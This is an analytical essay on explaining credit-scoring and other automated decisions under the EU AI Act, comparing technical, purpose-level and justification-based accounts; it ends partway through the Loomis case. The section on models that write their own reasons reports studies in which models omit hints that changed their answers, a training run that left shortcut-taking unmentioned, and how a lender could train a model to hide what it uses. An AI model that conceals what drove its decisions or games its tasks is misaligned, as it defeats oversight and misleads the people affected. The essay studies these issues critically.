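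Now suppose the model gives 2 points for each thousand euros of income up to 35,000 and nothing beyond that. The applicant still scores 520. If LIME uses only copies with incomes very close to hers, it reports 2 points per thousand. She might reasonably conclude that an income of 50,000 would get her the loan, but the model would give her 530 and refuse her again. If LIME includes copies with much higher incomes, it reports something between 0 and 2, which is wrong for both her present income and the higher ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes the general point that LIME is accurate only where the boundary between acceptance and refusal is roughly a straight line.

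Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues claim that the fidelity of a post-hoc explanation is always below one. This holds for the complex models that people most want explained, but it is too strong for models as simple as the loan formula.

### Matching the methods to the AI Act

A company that has to comply with the AI Act must still pick a method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer a way to choose. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, and a model-agnostic method works with any type of model.) They started from 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms, concentrated on those that at least ten of the surveys cited, and scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on three properties:

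- Faithfulness asks whether the explanation includes only inputs that influenced the output, leaves out none that did, and covers the model's full rationale.
- Robustness asks whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether the explanation is hard to manipulate.
- Complexity asks how short the explanation is and how much detail it gives.

The legal expert among the three then identified what different provisions of the Act require of an explanation. A mandatory property counts in full, a preferable one at 0.75 and a partial one at 0.5. The scoring excludes methods that give the wrong type of explanation, such as purely global methods when the provision calls for explaining an individual decision. The final score is the mean across the properties that the provision requires.

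For Article 86, which concerns explanations to affected people, SHAP gets 5 out of 5 on both required parts of faithfulness (1.0), 4 out of 5 on both parts of robustness (0.8) and 3 out of 5 for brevity (0.6). The mean is 0.80. SHAP comes first for every provision:

| Provisions of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanations to affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
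| Articles 13–14: information for deployers and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP to help build a set of if-then rules. LIME's scores come to only 0.40 for Article 86, because Sovrano and colleagues consider it unstable, easy to manipulate and less accurate than SHAP.

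These numbers express expert opinion. ChatGPT drafted the property scores, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised each one against the research literature. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings they tested, but they did not test changes to the property scores, which matter at least as much. SHAP's perfect scores for faithfulness also assume exact Shapley values, and a lender with a large model may have only estimates. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

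The study also leaves out readable models used directly to make decisions, so it can help a lender choose an explanation for its black-box model but can't help it decide whether to use such a model at all.

### Disagreement, instability and interest

The best-known criticism of these methods is *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which was published when the AI Act was still a draft. The paper used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person in a standard income dataset. SHAP gave a large role to the first of the twelve inputs, while DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, gave the largest to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with twenty inputs, the paper reported more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

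Bordt and colleagues argue that no explanation can be identified as the right one, because a complicated model has no unique "true internal reason" for its output. Each method measures something different about the model. Engineers who are debugging a model can accept this, and may even find several views of the problem useful. But when a lender refuses a loan, the lender and the applicant want different things. The lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, and the lender chooses the method, the settings and often the comparison group.

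The lender can take advantage of this without lying. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to another customer. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 50,000 euros would have been enough, and she would have no reason to check her payment record.

Developers can also make explanations deliberately misleading. Both LIME and KernelSHAP test the model on artificial applicants, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this. The developer builds a system that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones, so the explanation looks harmless.

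*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) partly defends feature attribution methods. It accepts that they often disagree, citing a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between supposedly interchangeable methods was below 0.5 (1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated). But many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The paper recommends checking first that the methods explain the same output with the same inputs, then that they use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent input, and then how much error comes from estimation. Disagreement counts against the methods only if these checks do not explain it.

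That advice is good for an engineer but less helpful to the applicant, who gets one explanation and probably doesn't know which baseline the lender used. Bordt and colleagues had also anticipated the reply that the methods measure different things, which is true. They were complaining about the freedom to choose among them.

Even with the same explanation method, two models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. Thackshanaramana B used SHAP to compare pairs of such models, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the explanation for one rating is mainly prior convictions and for the other mainly age.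 Thackshanaramana B also argues that more data will not eliminate these differences when the inputs interact, as the missed payment and the address did in the 40-point example.

I would not count this against SHAP on the technical reading.

Two models can reach the same yes-or-no decisions by different calculations, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. This is a problem for anyone who treats an explanation as a fact about the applicant. An applicant may be told that her income was the problem when an explanation of another model, equally good at the task, would have cited her payment record.

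Explanations can also change when the application changes little or not at all. Sometimes the difference reflects how the model works. If income above 35,000 euros has no further effect on the model's output, applicants earning 34,000 and 36,000 euros should get different explanations of what more income would do. The explanation method can also introduce differences of its own. LIME generates its altered copies of the application at random, so two runs can give the same applicant different coefficients. An applicant who sees only the explanations cannot tell whether the model or the method caused the difference.

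Günther and colleagues give these complaints a mathematical form. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. Take the contributions of −20, −30 and −10. If the applicant knows that the model is linear and knows the averages, she can divide −20 by her 10,000-euro shortfall to get 2 points per thousand euros, recover the −60 and the 5 in the same way, and then work out the starting value of 500, which gives her the entire formula. If the model could be a decision tree of any size, the same three numbers do not restrict how it might score anyone else. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for unrestricted trees but becomes informative when the trees are shallow. They prove similar results for counterfactuals, which become informative if the model's score cannot change too sharply between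 similar cases.

These proofs do not make the explanations false. A counterfactual the lender has tested is still true of that one altered application. But the applicant usually wants to infer more from it, such as what will happen if she applies again next year with a slightly different income. For that, she needs some assurance that the model is reasonably simple or smooth.

### Using a readable model instead

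In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Günther and colleagues quote her as saying that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". A readable model avoids this problem because people directly inspect the model that makes the decision. The result from Günther and colleagues strengthens her argument, since it suggests that local explanations are most dependable for models that are already fairly simple.

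The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. The OECD raises a version of this, warning that designers may have to use fewer variables. Accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders, because a worse model refuses more people who would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a simpler model would often have done nearly as well. There is some reason to expect this with credit data, because if many different models fit the same records about equally well, a readable one may be among them. Bordt and colleagues found that on a diabetes dataset a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of their predictions. But agreement does not establish accuracy, and the 6% on which the models differed could be the cases that matter most.

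No general figure can settle the dispute, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data and on how much effort goes into building the model. A lender can measure this loss on its own past loans. If a lender cites accuracy to justify using a model that nobody can read, it is reasonable to expect it to have measured the loss and to say how many better decisions the unreadable model makes.

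Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but argues that the remedy is no longer available in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes putting a readable layer between the language model and the decision. In a benefits case, the language model would read the claimant's documents and fill in variables such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, an explicit map of how variables depend on one another and with what probabilities, would then do the reasoning. Officials and claimants could inspect this reasoning but not how the language model turned the documents into variables, which Leonelli describes as the least certain part of the design.

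The point about language models applies less to the lender in the example, because its data already come as three numbers. The lender can still make the choice Rudin recommends.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mentions other responses, including audits that examine a model's weights directly and models that first predict concepts people recognise, then use those concepts to make a decision. Such a model might first estimate whether an applicant has a "stable income" and is a "reliable payer". The applicant could follow how these concepts led to the decision, but might reasonably ask how the model arrived at "reliable payer".

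### Models that write their own reasons

A language model appears to make these methods unnecessary, because a lender could give it the application, ask for a decision with reasons, and get several fluent paragraphs. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before their final answer.

Researchers test whether this text is faithful by planting hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In the loan case, the hint might be an employee's note on the file recommending refusal. If the note changed the outcome but the written reasons discuss only the missed payment, the reasons are unfaithful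 because they omit the note.

In a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models mentioned an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training and the model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's apparent opinion.

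These rates depend on what researchers count as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But even at the highest rate, about one case in ten had reasoning that did not mention what changed the answer.

The final answer, which is the text a customer would normally see, mentions such influences less often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. In 55.4% of cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The study searched for keywords, so some of the mentions may not acknowledge that the hint had any influence. A lender that kept the reasoning and sent only the answer would often have a more complete account than the applicant received.

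Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate the effect of training directly on written reasoning. The analysis covered shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the training pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less.

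The result matters for regulation because a lender would have a strong incentive to train its model to write acceptable explanations. If the lender penalised any mention of an applicant's address, the model might keep using the address but stop mentioning it.

Some reasoning may never appear as text. A TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes "recurrent depth", a technique that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A written chain of thought can cover less of the model's work as more of it happens this way.

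Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people monitor a model even if it does not exactly match the computation, and a chain of thought that mentions the employee's note gives the lender something to investigate. On the technical reading, however, the text is another output of the model, and it counts as an explanation only if it correctly reports what produced the decision, however fluent it is. The lender can test it much as the researchers did, by removing the missed payment from the file, running the application again several times, and seeing whether the decision changes.

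## The purpose-level reading: explaining what the system is for and why it is used

Rerunning the application without the missed payment would not show why the lender predicts defaults at all, why it counts addresses, or who set the threshold at 560. On the purpose-level reading, the lender must state its goal, the measurable quantity it predicts as a proxy for that goal, and its main choices of data and threshold. It must also say who made each choice and why. The European expert group asked for part of this under the term "business model transparency".

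Suppose a computer fitted the points in the loan formula to past loans, while people chose the inputs and the cutoff. The lender's account might then read:

> We make small consumer loans, and we want to lend only where we expect at least to break even. The score predicts whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years. We earn about 300 euros on a loan that a customer repays and lose about 2,700 on one that goes bad, so we break even when one loan in ten goes bad. Among past borrowers who scored close to 560, one in ten fell behind. Our head of credit risk proposed a cutoff of 560, and the board approved it. We count years at an address as a sign of a settled household. We would have preferred years in the same job, but they cost too much to check. We tested a formula without addresses on our old loans. For the same number of approvals, it let through nine more borrowers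 in every thousand who fell behind. We know that young people and renters move more often, and we check each year how the rule affects them.

The applicant could learn from this that the 560 cutoff depends on the lender's prices as well as on the borrowers. A lender that charged more and earned 675 euros on each repaid loan would break even if one borrower in five fell behind. If one in six people who score 520 fall behind, that lender could use the same formula and accept her.

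The choice of what to predict matters just as much. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a lender might use credit scoring to minimise defaults, to maximise profit, or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. Suppose a default costs the lender 2,700 euros. One applicant has a 5% chance of default but will probably repay early, leaving only 100 euros of profit, and another has an 8% chance of default but will otherwise pay the full 300. A model that predicts default ranks the first applicant higher, while one that predicts profit ranks the second higher, because the lender can expect to lose 40 euros on the first (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,700) and gain 60 on the second (0.92 × 300 − 0.08 × 2,700). A perfect technical account of either model would not explain why the lender chose to predict default or profit.

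Selbst and Barocas also want to know what the organisation does with the output. In their example, two lenders could be using identical models but act on the predictions differently. One automatically rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while the other, a credit union with a community mission, sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer.

### Dennett's three stances

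Some of the philosophical support for this reading comes from work on prediction. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move. The player could adopt any of three stances:

- From the physical stance, she applies the laws of physics to the machine's actual state and traces the effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle but take absurdly long.
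- From the design stance, she assumes that every part does its job and follows the program's instructions.
- From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, then asks what the best move would be.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. He saw the choice of stance as a practical matter. Someone can predict a move by attributing beliefs and desires to the computer without settling whether it really has any.

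The easier stances require more assumptions. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and a breakdown can be predicted only from the physical stance. The intentional stance also requires assuming that the design is good. If the chess program handles knights badly, a player who expects it to make the best move will be wrong whenever that move depends on a knight.

We take the design stance when we follow the loan formula from inputs to score. The lender's statement is harder to place, because it describes both what the parts are for and what people had in mind. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue that Dennett's design stance combines two different approaches. In the first, we assign purposes to a thing and its parts without thinking about a designer, as in Dennett's examples of buying an old iron to use as a doorstop and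 anchoring a boat with a mainframe computer. In the second, we assume that a rational designer gave the thing its purposes, and we apply the intentional stance to that designer.

Most of the lender's statement fits the second approach. It explains the formula as the result of the goals, beliefs and limited budget of the head of credit risk. The purpose-level reading is attractive mainly because people can usually give reasons for choosing a system even when nobody can follow how it works.

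### Treating the model as if it had reasons

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), applies the intentional stance to the model instead of its designers. His argument starts from the fact that these systems do jobs that people used to do. When a council bans tall buildings, nobody scans the councillors' brains to find out why. A sentence or two about what the council believed and wanted is enough for people to judge the decision. Zerilli argues that a machine in the same job should, at least at first, face the same standard. (Whether anything stricter would be a double standard is a separate dispute.)

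He then argues that a brief explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it lets people predict what the system will do at a rate well above chance. His example is a network that scores prisoners for parole. Suppose all it "believed" was a few simple rules, such as that anyone over 21 whose offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness is high-risk. Anyone could then predict that it would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. A short list of beliefs can also be enough to show that a system is unacceptable. If the network associated Hispanic heritage, or a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality, the prisoner would have grounds for a legal challenge without knowing any of the network's weights.

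However, Zerilli relies on LIME and other post-hoc methods to discover what the network "believes". His argument therefore shows that a technical finding can be useful when someone restates it as a short list of reasons, but it gives less support to the view that purposes are what matter. Zerilli concedes that the "desires" of such a model are close to trivial, since the parole network's only "desire" is to assign risk scores. Any richer goal, such as keeping prisons from overcrowding, belongs to the people who use it.

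He also assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive or ulterior motives, unlike a parole officer who secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release. This assumption is reasonable for a network that only outputs a score. It is less safe for a language model that decides and also writes its own reasons, because such models often leave out a hint that changed their answer. An omission does not prove deception, but it does mean that nobody should accept the stated reasons without checking them.

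*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests that the demand for explainability may itself be a reason to design AI systems that people can understand as agents. This would help only if people could still predict the system's behaviour in unfamiliar cases from the goals they saw in it.

### Understanding a system through its requirements

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that to understand a system, we should examine the decision to use it. He calls it a category error to say that nobody can understand a computer system, because people built it for a purpose and other people judged it fit for that purpose. Those who judged it fit must have had grounds, even if poor ones, and outsiders can ask what they were.

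Kroll borrows from logic the distinction between an extensional definition of a set, which lists its members, and an intensional one, which gives the rule for membership. By analogy, people understand a credit model extensionally by examining its inputs, outputs and outcomes, perhaps in a file of every application and result. They understand it intensionally by learning what the lender designed it to do, how it does that, and why the lender chose that design over others. Kroll would have reviewers ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how anyone knows the finished system meets the requirements. He would also ask whether a bad outcome came from one design or would have come from all of them. For the loan formula, this means asking whether every workable formula would have counted against people who move often, or only those that include addresses.

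Requirements can also constrain a model that nobody can interpret. Kroll describes how engineers in safety-critical fields start from invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the plane's control surfaces, so engineers fit several actuators in case one fails. A lender could require that an extra missed payment never raises anyone's score. It could test a large neural network for this by adding a missed payment to thousands of old applications and checking whether any score rises. If none did, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that the network meets the requirement.

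Kroll calls it malpractice rather than inscrutability when a firm applies a learning method to whatever data it has without asking what the result should capture. His example is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may go with a higher income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review would reject the model.

I think Kroll overstates how much of this information exists. He writes that information about design decisions is "always available", but elsewhere he describes badly documented development as remarkably common. He also accepts that design records generally do not reach the people who need them for review, so he wants outsiders to measure a system's outputs and outcomes as well. Even if the lender kept excellent minutes of the meeting where it chose 560, a refused applicant will probably never see them.

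### Readable rules that make no sense

People can follow a model's calculations without understanding why it uses a particular input. Selbst and Barocas discuss a reported finding that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer. Suppose our lender found a similar pattern in its loans and added 15 points for such a browser. Anyone could follow the new formula by hand, but few people could say what browsers have to do with repaying a loan.

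Selbst and Barocas call a model "inscrutable" when its rules are too many, too complex or too entangled for people to follow, and "nonintuitive" when it rests on patterns people cannot make sense of. They chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because they mean cases where intuition gives no guidance at all, rather than cases that contradict our expectations.

A description of the rules addresses inscrutability, but someone who finds the browser rule strange already has the description and wants to know why the rule exists. Selbst and Barocas argue that most calls for explainable models overlook this gap between description and justification because people unconsciously fill it with intuition. When people see that a model counts missed payments, they assume that missed payments indicate an unreliable borrower and feel that they have received a justification.

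Intuition catches some real errors, but people can find an intuitive story for almost anything. Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with a model meant to tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the model was mainly checking for snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photos tended to appear in snow. This explanation seems plausible because wolves live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the opposite story would have convinced them equally well.

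As an alternative, Selbst and Barocas propose documenting how people developed the model. They imagine a credit score that uses social media data, predicts default well, and turns down black applicants more often than white ones. Some of the rejected black applicants sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness. If she can refer only to the model, she can say only that the data show a connection. With records of the project, she might show that her team had compared two versions of the model, and that the one using social media data had the smaller racial disparity. Or the records might show that more obvious inputs would have worked as well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas consider reducing the disparity a worthy aim and avoiding the expense a harder case, but they want a court to be able to consider both.

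Nobody could have found either reason by inspecting the model, however readable it was, because it contains no record of the options the team rejected. This seems to me the best argument for the purpose-level reading.

Selbst and Barocas suggest an impact statement modelled on those in American environmental law. Developers would record the options they considered, the reasons for their choices, and the effects they expected from each option, including doing nothing. A firm might publish this statement or keep it private until a lawsuit or audit required it. They admit that neither intuition nor documentation will explain some models, and present the records as a complement to technical explanation.

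### What an output means to the person who gets it

The NIST report on psychology mentioned earlier, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), draws much the same distinction as NIST's framework, but from the recipient's perspective. It calls the mechanism behind an output its "explanation" and the output's meaning its "interpretation", which depends on the user's goals and values as well as the system's purpose. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

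His main example is an algorithm that recommends rejecting someone who has applied to rent a home. The explanation is that the developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability, and that this applicant's probability of success came out below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because he has no rental history. An applicant can understand this without knowing any statistics, and Broniatowski adds that it tells him what to do, which is to establish a rental history. (That is hard to do while landlords keep refusing him for not having one.)

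Broniatowski draws on research suggesting that people usually base decisions on the simplest "gist" that still makes a meaningful distinction, such as between "some risk" and "no risk". He expects developers to need details of the mechanism to find faults, and people who know the field but not machine learning to find the same details confusing. On this evidence, an applicant may understand less from a list of coefficients than from a one-sentence explanation.

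The sentence must still reflect the model accurately. An analyst can check this by putting the applicant's details into the equation and comparing how much each one contributes. If his income had counted most against him, the sentence about rental history would lead him to fix the wrong thing.

Broniatowski's report also includes a hierarchy for a loan-recommendation system, in which each level carries out a function specified by the level above. Our lender's hierarchy might have four levels, from top to bottom: avoiding losses, predicting who will fall three months behind, scoring three inputs, and the numbers 2, −60 and 5. The lower levels explain how the lender avoids losses, and the higher levels explain why a missed payment subtracts 60 points. The purpose-level reading requires an explanation of the top level, and most objections to it concern whether the purpose stated there matches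 the numbers at the bottom.

### Stated purposes can be false

An organisation can state a respectable purpose for a system and then use it for something else. Selbst and Barocas describe a list that Chicago used to predict the 400 people likeliest to be involved in violent crime in a given year. When the city sought funding, it said it would offer those people more social services, but in the end it only targeted them for surveillance. A system's purpose can also change over time. COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, was originally meant to identify who needed more support after leaving prison, and courts now commonly use it in deciding whom to detain before trial.

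Outsiders can check a stated purpose if it is specific. In Chicago, comparing the funding request with what the police did was enough to reveal the mismatch, without anyone examining the model. A record the lender wrote before the dispute is also harder to tailor to it than a reason its lawyers supply afterwards.

Sometimes technical evidence would not help. Selbst and Barocas imagine a predatory lender that uses an ordinary model of default risk to find good borrowers in underserved communities, then charges them far more than their risk warrants because they have few alternatives. An honest lender could use the same model. The wrong is in the pricing, which people can judge without examining the model.

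Technical evidence is needed when the doubtful claim is about the model or its data. Suppose a lender says it uses years at an address because they are a sign of a settled household, but they may only be a stand-in for age. An analyst could test this by comparing borrowers of the same age. If 25-year-olds who have just moved default no more often than 25-year-olds who have stayed put, and the same is true at 40 and 60, the lender's reason is probably wrong, even if the lender believes it.

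### The model may have learned something else

A harder problem arises when designers describe their intentions honestly but the model does something different. Selbst and Barocas recount a study by Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because they monitored their breathing and came in sooner, and doctors treated them more urgently. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed urgent care could have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive.

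A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff made payment reminder calls to borrowers who had recently moved, and these borrowers defaulted less as a result. A model trained on those loans might give extra points for a recent move. The lender might then trust the score and stop the calls, and the borrowers it had rated as safe would begin to default.

In both cases the statement of purpose is sincere but gives no warning of the fault. Dennett's account helps to explain why, since the intentional stance assumes a good design and so works worst where the design is faulty. Observers also cannot settle the matter by deciding what goal the model seems to have. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that several interpretations of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts its behaviour in its own context. For example, if every wolf in a set of photos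 stands in snow and no husky does, "it looks for wolves" and "it looks for snow" predict the same answers.

Only technical evidence can answer this objection. Testing the system on photos of wolves on grass would distinguish between the two interpretations without requiring anyone to read the weights. For systems that act in the world, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends trials in controlled settings, such as computer simulations, and compares them to how people learn to fly aeroplanes.

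But showing that something is wrong with a model also requires knowing what the model is for. The pneumonia model's prediction was accurate for the patients in its records. It counts as an error only because the hospital wanted to know who needed care, not who had survived after receiving it. An engineer who did not know the hospital's purpose could have examined the model thoroughly and reported that it worked.

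### Models with no single purpose

The purpose-level reading seems to assume that a system has a purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose language model may have customers who use it to write poems, summarise contracts and assess loan applications, so it cannot tell a loan applicant anything useful about what the model is for.

Kroll's argument suggests a reply, because he attaches responsibility to how people use a tool rather than to its details. If a lender uses a language model to assess applications, the lender has given it a purpose and can explain why. Vermaas and colleagues also allow for such cases. A person who props a door open with an old iron can explain what the iron is for without knowing what its maker intended.

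The reply works for the lender's own choices, such as the instructions it gives the model and whether staff check the results. But the lender probably cannot explain the developer's choice of training data, which the developer may have made without considering credit. The lender also cannot judge a language model as easily as a buyer can feel whether an iron is heavy enough to be a doorstop. To learn whether the model judges borrowers well, the lender would have to test it on past loans, see how often the borrowers it approves had repaid, and check whether rewording an application changes the decision. The lender therefore needs technical evidence to show that the model is fit for its purpose, even though it can state that purpose without any.

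### One applicant's case

The lender gives the same statement to an applicant who scored 520, one who scored 559, and one who got the loan. The statement therefore doesn't explain the decision in any individual applicant's case.

Kroll argues that an individual right to explanation is the wrong remedy for opacity because it misses effects that appear only across groups, such as discrimination, and fails to address the imbalance of power between the person and the system. A lender could give a thousand applicants accurate explanations without any of them learning that it refuses people from one district twice as often as people from another.

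That is a good reason to want more than individual explanations, but they are still necessary. If the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to another customer, no statement about goals and cutoffs will reveal it. She needs to know what data the lender held about her and how the model used them, which are technical facts about her case. Once she has those facts, the statement of purpose becomes useful. The lender has told her that it wants to predict whether she will fall behind, so by its own account another person's payment record should not affect her score. If the record is hers, she may still want the lender to justify refusing her because of it, which takes reasons about her particular case.

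## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the applicant really did miss the payment. The lender correctly tells her that, under its loan formula, this lowered her score by 30 points compared with an average applicant. She now knows one cause of her low score, but more detail about the calculation would not tell her why a missed payment should count against someone who wants a loan, or whether the lender is allowed to count it.

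Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A chemist might get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but only experiments can show whether the idea is right. Lawyers make a similar distinction. A judge may lean towards a ruling because of a hunch or a bad mood, then write a judgment that cites statutes and evidence, and an appeal court reviews the judgment. Górski (2026) remarks in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that nobody expects to see the pattern of neurons that fired in the judge's brain, but thinks that technical explanations of AI often offer people something much like that pattern.

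The causes of a decision matter in law when they are improper. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) notes that public decision-makers must avoid even the appearance of bias, so a well-argued ruling may be overturned if the judge had a stake in the case.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, also separate explanation from justification. They quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that a person who gives a reason usually states a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. "Your missed payment cost 30 points" describes one score. "Missed payments are good evidence that a borrower will fall behind" applies to everyone. (Usage varies. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" for reasons to use a model at all, which is closer to the purpose-level reading.)

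### Górski's argument

Górski applies this distinction to credit scoring. His argument has three premises:

1. Explanation, in the AI sense, is a technical notion that grew out of the needs of developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand a system and protect their interests.
3. The raw results of explanation methods do not give consumers this knowledge, and neither does a bare statement that AI was involved.

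Górski concludes that technical explanations alone are a "regulatory fiction" because the lender complies on paper and the borrower is no better off. He argues that the legal right to an explanation should therefore include a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and shows, step by step, how they lead to the outcome. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. He writes that Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions but still cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert has decided the matter.

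The first premise is a historical claim. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues similarly say that engineers developed these methods to find faults and improve their systems. The second premise rests mainly on legal doctrine. EU consumer credit law lets borrowers express their point of view on an automated assessment, and Górski argues that they need material for an argument to use that right.

Only the third premise depends much on evidence about users, and that evidence is thin. In one study that Górski cites, explanation methods highlighted the passages that had most influenced a model, and lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlights. In another, tax lawyers found technical explanations quite unlike the material they normally worked with. Górski adds his own experience of building such systems. None of this evidence comes from people who had been refused credit, and lawyers' confusion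 about highlighted text is little guide to how a borrower would react to a plain sentence about a missed payment.

The premise is also too broad. A technical method can produce the statement "You would have got the loan with an income of 50,000 euros", and the applicant can act on it. But it gives her no grounds for saying that the refusal was wrong. This is Górski's strongest point, and it holds whether or not borrowers find technical explanations confusing. His claim that justification is the "only path to genuine transparency" goes further than his premises support.

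### Justifying the refused loan

A justification for the applicant might read:

> Our file shows that you missed a loan payment in March. Under our lending rules, your income of 30,000 euros and your four years at your address do not make up for it. About one in six past borrowers with your score fell three months behind within two years, and we lend only when we expect no more than one in ten to do so. The law allows us to consider your payment record because it is financial information relevant to whether you can repay. If the record is wrong, you can tell us and we will score you again.

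The applicant could challenge the letter by showing that she made the payment, that the lender has approved others with the same record and circumstances, or that the figure of one in six is out of date. She could also question whether the lender should have considered how long she has lived at her address. EU consumer credit law limits these assessments to relevant and accurate information about a person's financial and economic circumstances. That clearly includes a missed payment, but it is less clear whether it includes length of residence.

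A list of contributions cannot show whether a decision is lawful. If the lender deducted points for a foreign nationality, SHAP could report "−30" for nationality in the same form as for the missed payment.

### Loomis and the secret risk score

According to Górski, the courts tolerated an unexplained score in the American case of Eric Loomis because the decision also had a separate rationale. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

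The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

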